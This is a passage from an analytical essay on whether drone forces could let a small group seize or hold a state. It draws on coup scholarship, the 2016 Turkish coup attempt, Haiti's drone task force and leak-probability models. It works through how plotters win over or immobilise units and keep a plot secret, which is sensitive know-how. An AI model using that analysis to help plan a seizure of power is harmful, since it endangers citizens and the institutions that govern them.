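Historians usually attribute more than half of the battlefield casualties in the world wars to artillery and mortars. An American infantry division in 1943 had about 14,000 men, and a little over 2,000, or 15%, served in its artillery. This comparison is rough, because the army had other gunners outside its divisions and infantrymen fired many of the mortars. But the share of soldiers who caused most of the casualties was not very different from that in Ukraine, where perhaps 9 to 13% of the armed forces work with drones and cause about three-quarters of Russian casualties.

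Governments nevertheless used a larger share of their people in these wars than ever before. Although artillery let fewer people do more of the killing, it increased the number of people governments needed. Shells could drive soldiers out of a trench, but infantry still had to occupy it. The guns also used so much ammunition that governments came to depend on munitions workers and railwaymen as well as soldiers.

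In 1917, the French army still needed its infantry's cooperation, even though artillery did most of the killing. After a failed offensive that spring, soldiers in around half of its divisions took part in mutinies, and many refused to attack. Most of the mutineers were infantrymen. Although the artillery stayed largely obedient, General Philippe Pétain could not go on as before. He had some of the mutineers shot, but he also put off large offensives and improved leave and food.

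Andreski's theory fits the twentieth century fairly well. Its mass wars coincided with a sharp fall in the income share of the richest and with more progressive taxes, and a handful of countries introduced universal suffrage around the First World War. But the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany raised enormous armies without giving their soldiers any say in government. Both had the strict hierarchy and the means of suppression that Andreski thought could cancel the effect.

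### Bomber crews

On the night of 9 March 1945, about 300 American B-29 bombers set fire to Tokyo and killed perhaps 100,000 people, most of them civilians. Each aircraft carried up to 11 men, or roughly 3,000 in all. The USF has about as many people in its strike crews. If their claims are right, they killed around 19,000 Russians in five months, far fewer than the bomber crews killed in one night.

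Those crews depended on a huge organisation. The US Army Air Forces had about 2.4 million people at their peak, and factories employed many more to build the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military Mission* (1960) described technology as greatly expanding the military establishment and making it and civilian society more dependent on each other.

Bombing was also a poor way to govern. People in German cities endured years of it without overthrowing the Nazi government. Japan surrendered after conventional bombing, a blockade, two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war. The United States then sent several hundred thousand troops to occupy the country, and ruled largely through the existing Japanese ministries because it needed people who knew how to run the country.

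British rule in Iraq is better evidence for the theory. Britain needed tens of thousands of British and Indian soldiers to suppress a revolt in 1920. In 1922 it handed military control to the Royal Air Force. Eight squadrons took over much of the garrison's work, and they bombed villages that defied officials or withheld taxes. This was much cheaper than keeping a large army. A small number of airmen reduced the number of soldiers the government needed to control the population, although Britain also relied on locally recruited troops, armoured cars, political officers and an Iraqi government. The method suited open country, where villages were easy to find, and a government that was willing to punish everyone in them.

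### Nuclear missile crews

By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Two officers in an underground control centre were responsible for each group of ten, so about 200 officers were on duty at any moment. Together they could have killed tens of millions of people.

A year later, the United States still had about 3.5 million people in its armed forces, more than half a million of them in Vietnam. Nuclear weapons were no use for holding a village or finding a guerrilla. According to *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of Regional Conflict in the Middle East* (1991), irregular wars could tear societies apart and be fought "in the teeth of nuclear weapons". The Soviet Union had the world's largest nuclear arsenal when it dissolved in 1991, but its leaders could not use missiles to make republics stay or officials follow orders from Moscow.

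The missile crews had little independent power either. They needed an authenticated order to launch, and a normal launch required officers in two control centres to act. These precautions made it hard for a few disloyal officers to use the missiles, and meant that an officer who seized a control centre would gain no means of governing the country.

Nuclear weapons may have reduced rulers' dependence on soldiers less directly, by making large wars between great powers less likely. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and many of its allies eventually did the same. If Andreski's theory is right, ordinary people should have lost some political influence as a result. Income inequality did rise in many of these countries in the following decades. Conscripts' loss of bargaining power is one possible reason, but so are changes in trade, taxation and trade unions.

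### Other reasons why rulers share power

Political rights did not shrink along with the armies. From the 1970s to the 1990s, elected governments replaced dictatorships in southern Europe, much of Latin America and most of the former Soviet bloc. In Quigley's scheme, democracy gave way to managerial bureaucracy after 1935, when armies of specialists replaced citizen soldiers. Defenders of the theory could say that institutions outlive the conditions that produced them, and that political rights will shrink later. They may be right, but a theory that allows a delay of any length is very hard to test.

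Politics may also shape armies. Reason's *Marxists* (1985) compared the number of full-time soldiers per 1,000 people in Marxist and other countries and argued that the structure of a regime shapes its armed forces. Onorato and colleagues found that democracies mobilised a larger share of their populations, which could mean that voters are more willing to fight or that governments grant the vote in return for military service. They have stronger evidence against the possibility that states built railways because they wanted large armies. Before the First World War, governments that expected a war tended to nationalise their railways but, with a few exceptions, did not build more track. They have no comparable evidence for missiles.

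Other changes during the same centuries may also have made armies larger. HistoryNet attributes mass armies partly to population growth and changes in farming and early industry, which left more healthy young men with poor economic prospects. Nationalism mattered too, though perhaps only once railways could supply the soldiers it inspired. Onorato and colleagues used literacy as a stand-in for nationalism and found that higher literacy rates were associated with larger armies only where railways were well developed.

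Taxation gives people influence that doesn't depend on fighting. A government that can win its wars with a few hundred technicians still has to pay them. If the money comes from millions of workers and businesses, those taxpayers can bargain over it. This is why Smith worried most about robots that replace workers as well as soldiers. He compared the result to states that live on oil and other natural resources, where rulers need less from their people and spend heavily on preventing rebellion.

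Military service does not always bring rights. The sociologist Yagil Levy treats the participation ratio as one of five factors that determine whether groups can turn their service into benefits in civilian life. Quigley did not think force was sufficient to sustain a state. In his 1976 lecture *Public Authority and the State in the Western Tradition*, he said that the Roman army never met a better one, and that the empire failed because nobody wanted to serve or pay taxes any more. This simplifies Roman history, but the general point holds for any ruler who needs people to work as well as to keep quiet.

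### What this history predicts for drones

Missiles and heavy bombers were useless for ruling a city because they would have destroyed it. An FPV drone can kill one person in a doorway and leave the building standing. A president who would gain nothing by bombing his own capital could use drones against the organisers of a march or people who broke a curfew. Because of this difference, the fact that nuclear weapons did not free rulers from depending on other people is weak evidence that drones will also fail to do so.

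Iraq in the 1920s is a closer precedent. It suggests that drones could replace many of the soldiers a government uses to punish open defiance, but that the government would still need officials, informers and some troops on the ground. Drones should also let governments punish defiance from the air in towns, where bombing a whole street would be too destructive.

Precise weapons are only useful to someone who knows whom to attack. Quigley (1983) argued in *Introduction to Weapons Systems and Political Stability* that American forces in Vietnam killed many people without breaking the Viet Cong because they did not recognise the organisation they were fighting. A drone crew has the same difficulty with an underground opposition. Until software can reliably find out who its members are and where they sleep, a ruler needs police and informers to do it.

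The theories disagree about the longer term. If drones replace infantry, Andreski's ratio will fall and soldiers will have less bargaining power. So far, though, Ukraine and Russia are adding drone crews while keeping very large armies. By Quigley's standard, an FPV drone looks more like a rifle than a knight's armour, because it is cheap and pilots learn the basics within weeks. In a 1961 passage quoted by the Independent Institute (1983), Quigley hoped for weapons so cheap and easy to use that guerrillas could defeat powerful states and democracy could revive. Whether drones will do this depends partly on whether rebels can get them and keep them flying.

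Any change that works through soldiers' bargaining power is likely to be slow. France used railways in war in 1859 but did not adopt lasting universal conscription until 1905. A controller who already has a loyal drone force would not have to wait for such a change before turning it against the government.

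## Can a small force with much of the firepower take or hold a state?

A controller who turned a drone force on the government would have to seize power, which can take a single night, and then keep it for years. Small forces have often seized power. In December 1967, Major Maurice Kouandété overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) with about 60 soldiers. Plotters are usually much weaker than the army as a whole, so anyone who studies coups has to explain why the rest of the army lets them win.

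### Why soldiers back the side they expect to win

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh examined 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. According to Lawfare, a majority of the world's countries had at least one attempt in that period, as did 80% of those in sub-Saharan Africa. But scholars rarely studied the failures, as War on the Rocks points out, which made it hard to say what successful plotters had done differently.

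Some scholars had treated a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, and others as an election, in which soldiers support the side they prefer. Singh treats it as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that officers have trouble telling whether a coup in progress will succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. So they try to guess which side will win and join it.

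Suppose a capital has two battalions, whose colonels have to choose a side before they can talk to each other. Both would rather keep the government. If both back it, the coup fails and each gets a payoff of 10. If both join the coup, each gets 6. If they split, their battalions fight and each gets −20. These numbers are invented, and A's payoff comes first:

| | B joins the coup | B stays loyal |
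|---|---|---|
| A joins the coup | 6, 6 | −20, −20 |
| A stays loyal | −20, −20 | 10, 10 |

Suppose two colonels, A and B, must each decide whether to join a coup. Both prefer the government, so each values its survival at 10 and a successful coup at 6, while a split between them costs each 20. If A thinks B will join with probability p, joining is worth 6p − 20(1 − p) to him, and staying loyal is worth 10(1 − p) − 20p. Joining is better when p is above 30/56, or about 54%. The colonels will therefore overthrow a government they both prefer if each thinks the other is slightly more likely than not to join. If a split costs each of them 100 instead of 20, the threshold falls to 51%, and their preferences matter even less.

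A also has to think about what B has heard and what B thinks A has heard. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces this part of Singh's argument to Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, which is information that everyone has and knows the others have. Unlike a whispered message, a television broadcast creates common knowledge, which is why plotters are so eager to capture the studio. Singh found that plotters who could make their success look inevitable were much more likely to succeed.

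A drone force could change both beliefs and payoffs. Soldiers who have watched drones stop an army may assume that whoever has the drones will win, and side with them. Plotters could also threaten to hunt down any officer who resists. If a colonel gets −100 for staying loyal while the other joins, and the rest of the table is unchanged, he will join once he sees a 22% chance that the other will. The threat only works if he believes it and the government has no similar weapon. In Ukraine, the brigades have their own drone crews.

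Australian Outlook objects that the model assumes both factions care more about avoiding bloodshed within the army than about their own beliefs. It also considers Singh's statistical test weak because the test uses only two factors, the rank of the plotters and the outcomes of past coups. Singh thinks senior officers succeed more often because people believe them when they say they are in control. But generals also have more troops, so their success also fits the view that coups are battles. Firepower may well matter more than Singh allows, although it can't by itself explain how 60 soldiers took over Dahomey.

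### How few people a plotter needs

In *Coup d'État* (1968), the strategist Edward Luttwak advised plotters to ignore any military unit that could not reach the capital in time to intervene. They should recruit a few of the other units to carry out the coup and immobilize the rest. They could immobilize a unit by winning over or detaining its commander, or by having a technician disable its radios or transport.

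A hypothetical army has 40 battalions of 600 soldiers each, and 30 of them are more than a day away from the capital. The plotters recruit two of the ten battalions nearby and need the other eight to do nothing until morning. The coup then requires 1,200 people to act, or 5% of the army, and 4,800 to stand aside.

To explain why those eight battalions stay in their barracks, Luttwak would give more weight to the plotters' preparations, and Singh to the colonels' guesses about what the others would do. On either account, few people have to act. The political scientist Erica De Bruin, quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, observes that plotters who coordinate widely in advance may not even need to move troops; they "simply announce that they have taken power."

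Long before drones, coups needed few people to act. A drone company might replace the 1,200 soldiers, and some writers expect a few automated battalions could. But the plotters would still have to worry about the 4,800.

### How rulers make it harder to stand aside

Many rulers know of this problem and keep forces that have a reason to fight for them. *Coup-Proofing* (1999), an article by the RAND analyst James Quinlivan, describes how rulers did this in Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia. They gave sensitive posts to relatives and members of their own sect or tribe, had several security agencies watch the army and one another, and built a second army beside the regular one, such as Iraq's Republican Guard. Quinlivan noted that the second army only had to be able to defeat the disloyal units that could get near the capital, not the whole regular army.

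Political scientists call the use of such rival forces counterbalancing. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested its effects with data on security forces across countries and over time, along with sixteen case studies. She found that counterbalancing makes a coup attempt more likely to fail, mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist, and less because it makes coordination between the forces harder.

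The colonels' game shows why a reason to resist matters. Suppose B commands a presidential guard and expects the plotters to disband it even if he helps them. If his payoff from joining a successful coup is −10 instead of 6, he will join only if he thinks the chance that A joins is above 75%.

Counterbalancing can provoke coup attempts, because officers in the regular army may resent a new rival. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin found that creating a militia or intelligence service raises the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while creating a presidential guard or militarised police force has no significant effect. Counterbalancing also doesn't seem to deter coup attempts. A reviewer for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, already doubted that it does much to prevent coups and thought De Bruin's results supported that view. De Bruin also warns that a coup attempt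 that meets armed resistance can turn into a civil war.

A president who distrusts his army might like a separate drone branch, because he could pay a few thousand people well at little cost. De Bruin's evidence suggests that it would help him defeat a coup by the army but would not make one less likely. If the drone branch itself tried to take power, the army, the police and the guard would each have to consider how they would fare under its rule.

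### Turkey in July 2016

On the night of 15 July 2016, a small but heavily armed faction of the Turkish armed forces tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The Turkish General Staff counted 8,651 participants, or 1.5% of military personnel, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Military says 8,651 soldiers participated in Turkey's coup attempt*. They used 35 planes, including 24 fighter jets, 37 helicopters and three ships. Bianet adds that eight of the helicopters were attack helicopters and that the plotters had 246 armoured vehicles, including 74 tanks.

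The count comes from the side that defeated the coup. The government blamed followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen and had a reason to present the plotters as a small clique. But the 8,651 include 1,676 privates and 1,214 military students, and some of them later said their officers had told them they were going on an exercise, so the number of willing plotters may have been lower. Nobody knows how many more officers would have joined if the coup had looked likely to succeed.

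*Failed Coup Attempt in Turkey* (Kozak, Pavlik and Cafarella, 2016) reports that, shortly before midnight, army and gendarmerie units seized Istanbul's Atatürk airport, major bridges over the Bosphorus and the General Staff's headquarters in Ankara. Aircraft attacked the headquarters of the intelligence service, the presidential palace and parliament. The official timeline of the Turkish Consulate General in Jeddah also lists an explosion at the police special operations centre near Ankara and the capture of the chief of the General Staff, Hulusi Akar.

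The plotters failed to silence the government. Prime Minister Binali Yıldırım called the events an insurrection in phone calls to television channels. Erdoğan then appeared on a private channel by video call and asked people to take to the streets. Crowds confronted soldiers on the bridges, and the commander of the First Army in Istanbul came out against the coup. The police played a major role in stopping it, according to ISW's *Partial assessment of Turkey's post-coup* (2016). The Turkish Embassy in Washington's *Facts on the July 15th Coup Attempt* (2016) also credits the media, the public and all the political parties. A government would be expected to claim broad support, but this description seems fair. At least 246 people died and more than 2,000 were injured, according to Gulf News' *8,651 soldiers took part in Turkey coup attempt*.

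Singh's account fits these events well. Every time the president or prime minister spoke on television, other commanders had evidence that the plotters were not in control, and bombing parliament did not change that impression. The plotters most needed to arrest ministers and keep the television studios off the air, which the jets could not do. The soldiers on the bridges could have cleared the crowds by firing into them without restraint, but many were conscripts and might have stopped obeying.

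Drones would have suited the plotters better than fighter jets in some ways. A crew could have attacked police commanders one by one or picked out the leaders of a crowd. Killing Erdoğan might have changed the outcome, but the plotters already had helicopters and special forces for that task. They lacked up-to-date knowledge of where he was, and he left his resort shortly before soldiers arrived to capture him. They also started hours earlier than planned because they feared that the intelligence service had found them out. The coup attempt in Turkey shows that a force with fighter jets, tanks and 1.5% of the personnel can lose within a day to people with much weaker weapons. It failed for too many reasons to prove that firepower never decides a coup.

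### Whom a ruler has to keep satisfied

Plotters who succeed need people to run the country for them. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow proposed a way to count these people. Their "selectorate" is everyone who has a say in choosing the ruler, and their "winning coalition" is those members whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. The coalition may be close to half of the voters in a democracy, or a few hundred generals, party officials and businessmen in a dictatorship.

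In selectorate theory, a ruler with a small coalition buys its loyalty with private rewards. Suppose he has $100 million a year to spend and needs 1,000 supporters from a selectorate of 100,000. He could pay each of them $100,000. A rival could promise the same, but once in power he would need only 1,000 people, and a supporter who defected would have about a 1% chance of being one of them. Defecting would therefore be worth about $1,000 a year, leaving aside what the rival pays in advance. The ruler can keep his coalition for little more than $1 million a year and spend the rest as he likes. If he needed 50,000 supporters, the chance would be 50%, and their loyalty would cost him at least $50 million a year.

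If drones allowed a ruler to do without most of his generals, his coalition would be smaller and cheaper, but it would still include anyone who could bring him down by withdrawing support, armed or not, such as tax officials and power station engineers. The low price of loyalty also depends on the ruler having plenty of replacements. If only a few hundred people can keep a drone force working, a rival would need the same people, and they could ask for far more than $1,000.

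### Work that strikes don't do

A new government would probably want guards at ministries, broadcasters, power stations and bridges. Suppose it wants six guards on duty day and night at each of 100 such sites. A week has 168 hours, so if each guard works 40 hours, every position takes 4.2 people. The 100 sites would need about 2,500 guards, roughly the number of people in the USF's strike crews in spring 2026. A drone crew could reduce this number by watching several sites at once, but guards would still be needed to check passes at the entrances.

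Arrests take even more work. To arrest a union leader, police officers have to find him, enter the building, take him away and hold him somewhere. A drone can kill him, but then the police can't question him about who else is in his organisation.

Ukraine has had strong reasons to use as few infantry as possible, so its experience is a good guide to how far drones can replace people on the ground. Michael Kofman and Rob Lee, analysts who often visit the front, have argued that Ukraine's shortage of infantry leaves gaps in its line. Russian soldiers slip through in ones and twos, even though drones kill many of them on the way. They entered the city of Pokrovsk this way in 2025, and Ukraine had to send soldiers to search the buildings for them.

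Drones let fewer people hold a stretch of front, as OSW reports. Soldiers sometimes surrender to drones, but they must still walk to someone who can take them into custody.

Holding a city full of civilians takes more people than holding a trench line. In a 1995 article, Quinlivan compared past operations and found that governments had used about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants in places with serious unrest, such as Malaya and Northern Ireland, and one to four per 1,000 in peaceful places. Later researchers have not found a clear threshold at 20, so the ratio is only a rough guide. At that ratio, a city of three million would need about 60,000 soldiers and police.

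### Haiti's drone task force

A small force of specialists with drones has been fighting for control of Haiti's capital since March 2025. Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé created the unit, which Haitians call the Task Force, to attack the country's gangs with explosive drones. Vectus Global, a private military company run by Blackwater founder Erik Prince, supports the unit, and almost 200 of the company's contractors work with Haitian police officers, according to Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026). The Task Force operates outside the normal oversight of the national police, according to IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months*. Its main opponent is Viv Ansanm, a coalition of gangs with an estimated 12,000 to 20,000 members, about 3,000 of them heavily armed, according to ABC Color's *Cinco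 fuerzas nacionales y extranjeras enfrentan a las bandas armadas en Haití* (2026).

The drones have killed a lot of people for a team of this size. Human Rights Watch counted 1,243 deaths between March 2025 and January 2026, or about six for every contractor, according to Reuters' *1200 people dead as Haitian security forces ramp up targeting of gangs* (2026). They died in 141 operations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Civilians killed by Haiti gov’t drone strikes*, or almost nine per operation. Il Post treats each operation as a single drone and compares this with Ukraine, where a drone usually kills one person. Crowded streets may explain some of the difference, but an operation can also involve many drones. Paton Walsh and Hu (2026) report more than 2,000 strikes by October 2026 in *Inside Erik Prince’s secretive operation taking on Haiti’s gangs*.

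The Human Rights Watch count includes at least 43 adults who reportedly did not belong to criminal groups and 17 children, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Paton Walsh and Hu added up the United Nations' reports and got 85 civilian deaths from drones by October 2026. Relatives of the dead and gang members told Il Post that the drones had killed hundreds of civilians. Investigators can hardly reach some places, which makes it difficult to establish who belonged to a gang there, especially as UNICEF estimates that 30 to 50% of gang members are children. Other weapons may harm more bystanders than drones do. Between April and June 2026, security operations killed or injured at least 95 people without gang ties, nine of them in drone operations, according to ABC Color's *Más de 1.400 personas fueron asesinadas en Haití entre abril y junio* (2026).

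After a year of strikes, the gangs had lost little ground. Hürriyet Daily News reported in March 2026 that they controlled 90% of the capital. The same month, the UN's human rights office found that they were still consolidating their hold and that one in four Haitians lived in areas they controlled (Pelaez-Fernandez and Morland, 2026, *Gangs tighten grip on Haiti despite more aggressive policing, UN report finds*). In April, Haitian police claimed to control 72% of the capital (Africanews, 2026, *Haitian PM says Gang Suppression Force is making an impact*). The front can't have moved that far in a few weeks, so the police must have been using a looser definition of control or exaggerating.

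The government made some progress later in the year. In July, the United Nations (2026) reported that gangs had retreated from some strategic places, but called the gains "partial and fragile". By September it credited security operations with halting the gangs' expansion in the capital. However, gang members whom police had driven out of the Bel Air and La Saline districts gradually came back, according to Radio Télévision Caraibes' *Plus de 1 100 morts en Haïti en trois mois, selon l'ONU* (2026). The underlying problem, according to EWN's *Haiti gangs under pressure but adapting to crackdown*, was that the security forces followed gangs to the outskirts and left too few people behind to hold what they had retaken.

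Haitian and foreign forces retook more territory after ground troops arrived. El Salvador sent about 2,500 soldiers in October, after gangs ambushed four Salvadorans who are still missing. In early December, the forces retook a power plant and the coast guard's headquarters in Carrefour, on the edge of the capital, according to ABC News' *Forces snatch critical territory back from Haitian gangs as many celebrate* (2026). El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, said the police, the coast guard, Vectus and his own troops carried out the operation together. No police officer had worked at Carrefour's police station for more than three years.

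This is not a clean comparison of drones with soldiers, because Haiti also trained 1,192 new police officers in the spring, and a UN-authorised Gang Suppression Force had grown to 2,181 people by October. A cleric who has lived in Haiti for many years told Il Post that drones had enabled the police to capture an important mountain checkpoint. But he doubted that the police and soldiers had enough people to hold the districts they had recently taken, and Paton Walsh and Hu say that Prince's force is not designed to hold such areas.

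Haiti is still very short of people for that job. Its police had no more than 8,000 active officers in 2025, according to Boston 25 News' *Thousands demonstrate in Haiti's capital to praise Bukele and Salvadoran troops*. Adding 1,400 Haitian soldiers, the Gang Suppression Force, the Salvadorans and Vectus brings the total to roughly 14,000, or 1.2 for every 1,000 people in a country of nearly 12 million. This is less than a tenth of Quinlivan's figure for places with serious unrest.

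### What terror from the air can do

Drones have had some effects in Haiti without anyone occupying the ground. The gangs abandoned central districts that drones had often targeted, although police operations were also pushing them out. Prince told Paton Walsh and Hu that the police used to lose a truck every week to ambushes and no longer do. Reuters reported that residents told Human Rights Watch they were afraid to leave home.

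The gangs adapted to the strikes by spreading into the countryside and forcing more children to join. They also killed residents they suspected of helping the security forces, according to Africa Global Village's *Haiti* (2026). One gang near the capital took dozens of hostages, and its leader threatened to kill them if drones hurt his men.

Russia has used drones against civilians on a larger scale in Kherson, a Ukrainian city that Russian troops left in 2022 but can still strike from across the river. Russian drone crews have chased pedestrians, cars, buses and ambulances. By May 2025 they had killed nearly 150 civilians in the area, according to a UN commission of inquiry, which called the attacks crimes against humanity. Many residents have left, and those who remain avoid going out in the open. But the city's officials still answer to Kyiv, and Russia collects no taxes there.

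Drones are better at enforcing a ban than at getting people to do something. A crew can see whether anyone is breaking a curfew, but not whether a tax inspector is doing his job honestly or a railway engineer is working slowly on purpose. To find that out, a ruler needs other inspectors and engineers who are willing to report their colleagues. Haiti's gangs also rule by terror, but they have thousands of members to staff checkpoints and extort money from residents.

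Drone terror would be most useful to a ruler who already has a police force and a civil service. The president who sends a drone company to parliament could probably keep crowds off the streets for several days, and perhaps keep the 4,000 soldiers in their garrison. If officials and other commanders concluded during those days that he had won, they might go back to work for him. Otherwise he would have nobody to carry out his orders, even if the streets stayed empty.

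## Are a few specialists easier to win over than a mass army?

The president who wants to surround parliament with drones first needs operators who will fly them. If he prepares in secret, one person who reports him can ruin the plan, whereas someone who refuses an open order leaves him one crew short. A smaller force makes the secret much easier to keep, but it doesn't by itself make anyone less likely to refuse.

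### Leaks and refusals

Suppose a plotter approaches people one at a time, and each exposes the plan with probability p, whatever the others do. The chance that none of n people exposes it is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, this chance is 82% for 20 people, 13% for 200, about two in a billion for 2,000, and less than 10^−400 for 100,000.

At that value of p, if a plotter has to ask everyone he needs, drones that cut the number from 100,000 people to 2,000 barely help him, because both plans are almost certain to fail. Drones that cut it to a few dozen help him a great deal. To have an even chance of keeping the plot secret, he can accept a 3.4% chance of exposure from each person if he asks 20 people, but only 0.035%, or about one in 2,900, if he asks 2,000.

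If each operator has a 10% chance of refusing to attack, on average 90% will remain, whether the force has 20 people or 100,000. But the share who refuse varies more by chance in a small force. If 20 people decide independently, there is a 12% chance that nobody refuses and a 4% chance that a quarter or more do. Among 2,000, the share who refuse will almost always be between 8 and 12%.

The loss can be larger than 10% because operators depend on one another. If a strike crew needs all three of its members and each has a 10% chance of refusing, only 73% of crews can work. If each strike crew also needs a three-person reconnaissance crew, only 53% can work. Officers could combine the remaining people into new crews, but this takes time, and the president may have only one night.

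The effect of a refusal also depends on which crews refuse. Suppose that in a force of a hundred crews, ten each match the 414th Brigade's rate of 30 hits a month per crew, and the other ninety each make the average of three. The best ten would make 300 of the force's 570 monthly hits, so the force would lose more than half of its hits if only those ten refused.

### When units decide together

Soldiers rarely decide alone whether to obey. Suppose a president needs at least 70% of a force of 2,000 drone operators, and each operator has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, he is almost certain to have enough. If they all follow one commander, who also has a 10% chance of refusing, there is a 10% chance that he will have no operators at all.

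Suppose the order is so outrageous that each person has a 60% chance of refusing. Independent operators would leave him with about 40% of the force, which is too few. The single commander gives him a 40% chance of having all of it. A force that sticks together is therefore slightly less likely to carry out an order most people would accept, but much more likely to carry out one most people would reject.

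A plotter can also keep his plan secret more easily by telling only commanders. He could win over 20 company commanders and tell their 2,000 subordinates nothing until the last moment. If each person told has a 1% chance of exposing him (p = 1%), he would have an 82% chance of secrecy, compared with about two in a billion if he told the subordinates too. But he could do the same with a mass army. An army of 100,000 in brigades of 4,000 has 25 brigade commanders, and the chance that none of them exposes him is 78%. If commanders can bring their units with them, drones hardly improve his odds. Plotters have rarely needed the whole army anyway, as Luttwak's advice to recruit only a few units near the capital implies.

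Commanders who join a revolt can't always bring their units with them. In April 1961, four French generals seized Algiers with the help of professional paratroopers from the Foreign Legion. President Charles de Gaulle appealed to the army's conscripts over the radio, many of them refused to follow officers who had joined the revolt, and the revolt collapsed within days. A unit may also carry out an order that its commander refuses. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army against demonstrators in Beijing, but it went without him.

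Algiers is some evidence that a small professional force is easier to win over than conscripts. But some elite soldiers have refused orders. During the Moscow coup attempt of August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha Group would not storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out. In February 2011, two Libyan fighter pilots flew their jets to Malta and said they had orders to bomb protesters. These cases are too few to show how often elite soldiers refuse, and historians are more likely to remember a refusal that changed events than a quiet act of obedience.

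### How often people give secrets away

The value of p makes an enormous difference to a plotter, and nobody has measured it for coups. The best-known estimate for conspiracies in general comes from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. He wanted to know whether thousands of people could hide something like a faked moon landing. He assumed that one leak from an insider would end a conspiracy, that leaks were independent, and that everyone involved had the same small chance p of leaking in a given year. The probability that a group of N people has leaked after t years is then

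L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme; the Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and misleading forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had been at least 50% likely to come out by the time it did.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
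|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest estimate of how likely each person was to leak, to be generous to conspirators. Even so, he found that at most about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years before the chance of exposure passed 5%. The USF's strike crews had roughly that many people in spring 2026, and a plotter would need them to keep quiet for much less than five years.

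The next table uses the simple formula (1 − p)^n to calculate the chance that nobody leaks. The column for the 1% example gives that chance after one approach to each person. The other two columns use Grimes's highest and lowest estimates and give the chance after a year.

| People who know | p = 1% | p = 245 in a million | p = 4.1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 99.5% | 99.99% |
| 200 | 13% | 95% | 99.9% |
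| 2,000 | two in a billion | 61% | 99% |
| 100,000 | practically zero | practically zero | 66% |

In the middle column, reducing the number of people from 100,000 to 2,000 turns a hopeless plan into one that would probably stay secret for a year. So whether a force of a few thousand helps a plotter who must ask everyone depends on whether p is closer to 1% or to Grimes's estimates.

In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), the journalist Martin Robbins and the economist Richard Tol criticised Grimes's equations for groups whose size changes. *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) explains that some of the curves sloped downwards, as if an exposed secret could become secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this, and his results for groups of constant size did not change. Another oddity remains, even in his later paper *Medical disinformation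 and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. Because φ can never exceed 1, a conspiracy of any size has at least a 37% chance of lasting a year, which is why his largest conspiracies all take a little over three years to reach a 95% chance of failure.

The estimates of p are a bigger problem. The 30,000 people Grimes counted for PRISM were the NSA's entire staff, and Robbins points out that only hundreds or even tens may have known. If it was 300, p would be a hundred times higher. But Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes could only use secrets that had come out. If many others never do, the true p is lower.

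Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's objection that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Edward Snowden, for example, discovered the surveillance programme and chose to reveal it. In a small drone force, too, mechanics, clerks and soldiers in the next building could expose a plot that nobody had asked them to join. But people can take part in a conspiracy without understanding it. A crew that believes it is about to attack foreign agents doesn't know there is a plot to expose. Many conspiracies also need only brief secrecy, as with a coup that can be over in a night.

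Each person who knows about a coup plot is probably much more likely to expose it than each person involved in the scandals Grimes studied. An FBI analyst in one of those scandals could keep quiet by carrying on with his job. An officer whom plotters approach has to choose between joining a crime that may get him killed and reporting it for a likely reward. On the afternoon of Turkey's coup attempt in 2016, an army helicopter pilot told the intelligence service that plotters wanted him to help abduct its chief.

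If one approach in a hundred ends like this, a plotter can approach a few dozen people at most before the risk becomes too great. He can lower the risk by asking only people he knows well, but few people know 2,000 others well enough to trust them with their lives.

### Why drone operators might be easier to win over

A president already in office needs less secrecy, since he can send an order down the chain of command and justify it as a response to an emergency. His main worry is that soldiers will refuse, so a small force helps him only if its members are less likely to refuse than other soldiers.

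A ruler could try to choose such people. Ukrainian civilians can sign contracts that guarantee them service as drone operators, and soldiers who want to become pilots must first pass a certified course, according to Kyiv Post. Ukraine uses these courses to teach people to fly, but a ruler could also use them to keep out anyone he distrusted. He could also hire foreigners, who are less likely to have relatives in the crowd. Foreigners make up almost a tenth of one Ukrainian unit that hunts Russian pilots, according to *Mladić koji se bori za Ukrajinu*, Večernji list's Croatian account of a report in The Times.

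A small force is also cheap to reward. An extra $2,000 a month for 2,700 strike-crew members would cost about $65 million a year, while the same raise for 600,000 soldiers would cost $14.4 billion. But a rival could also afford to offer the crews $65 million. Ukraine's points scheme is a poor model for buying personal loyalty, because it rewards units with equipment.

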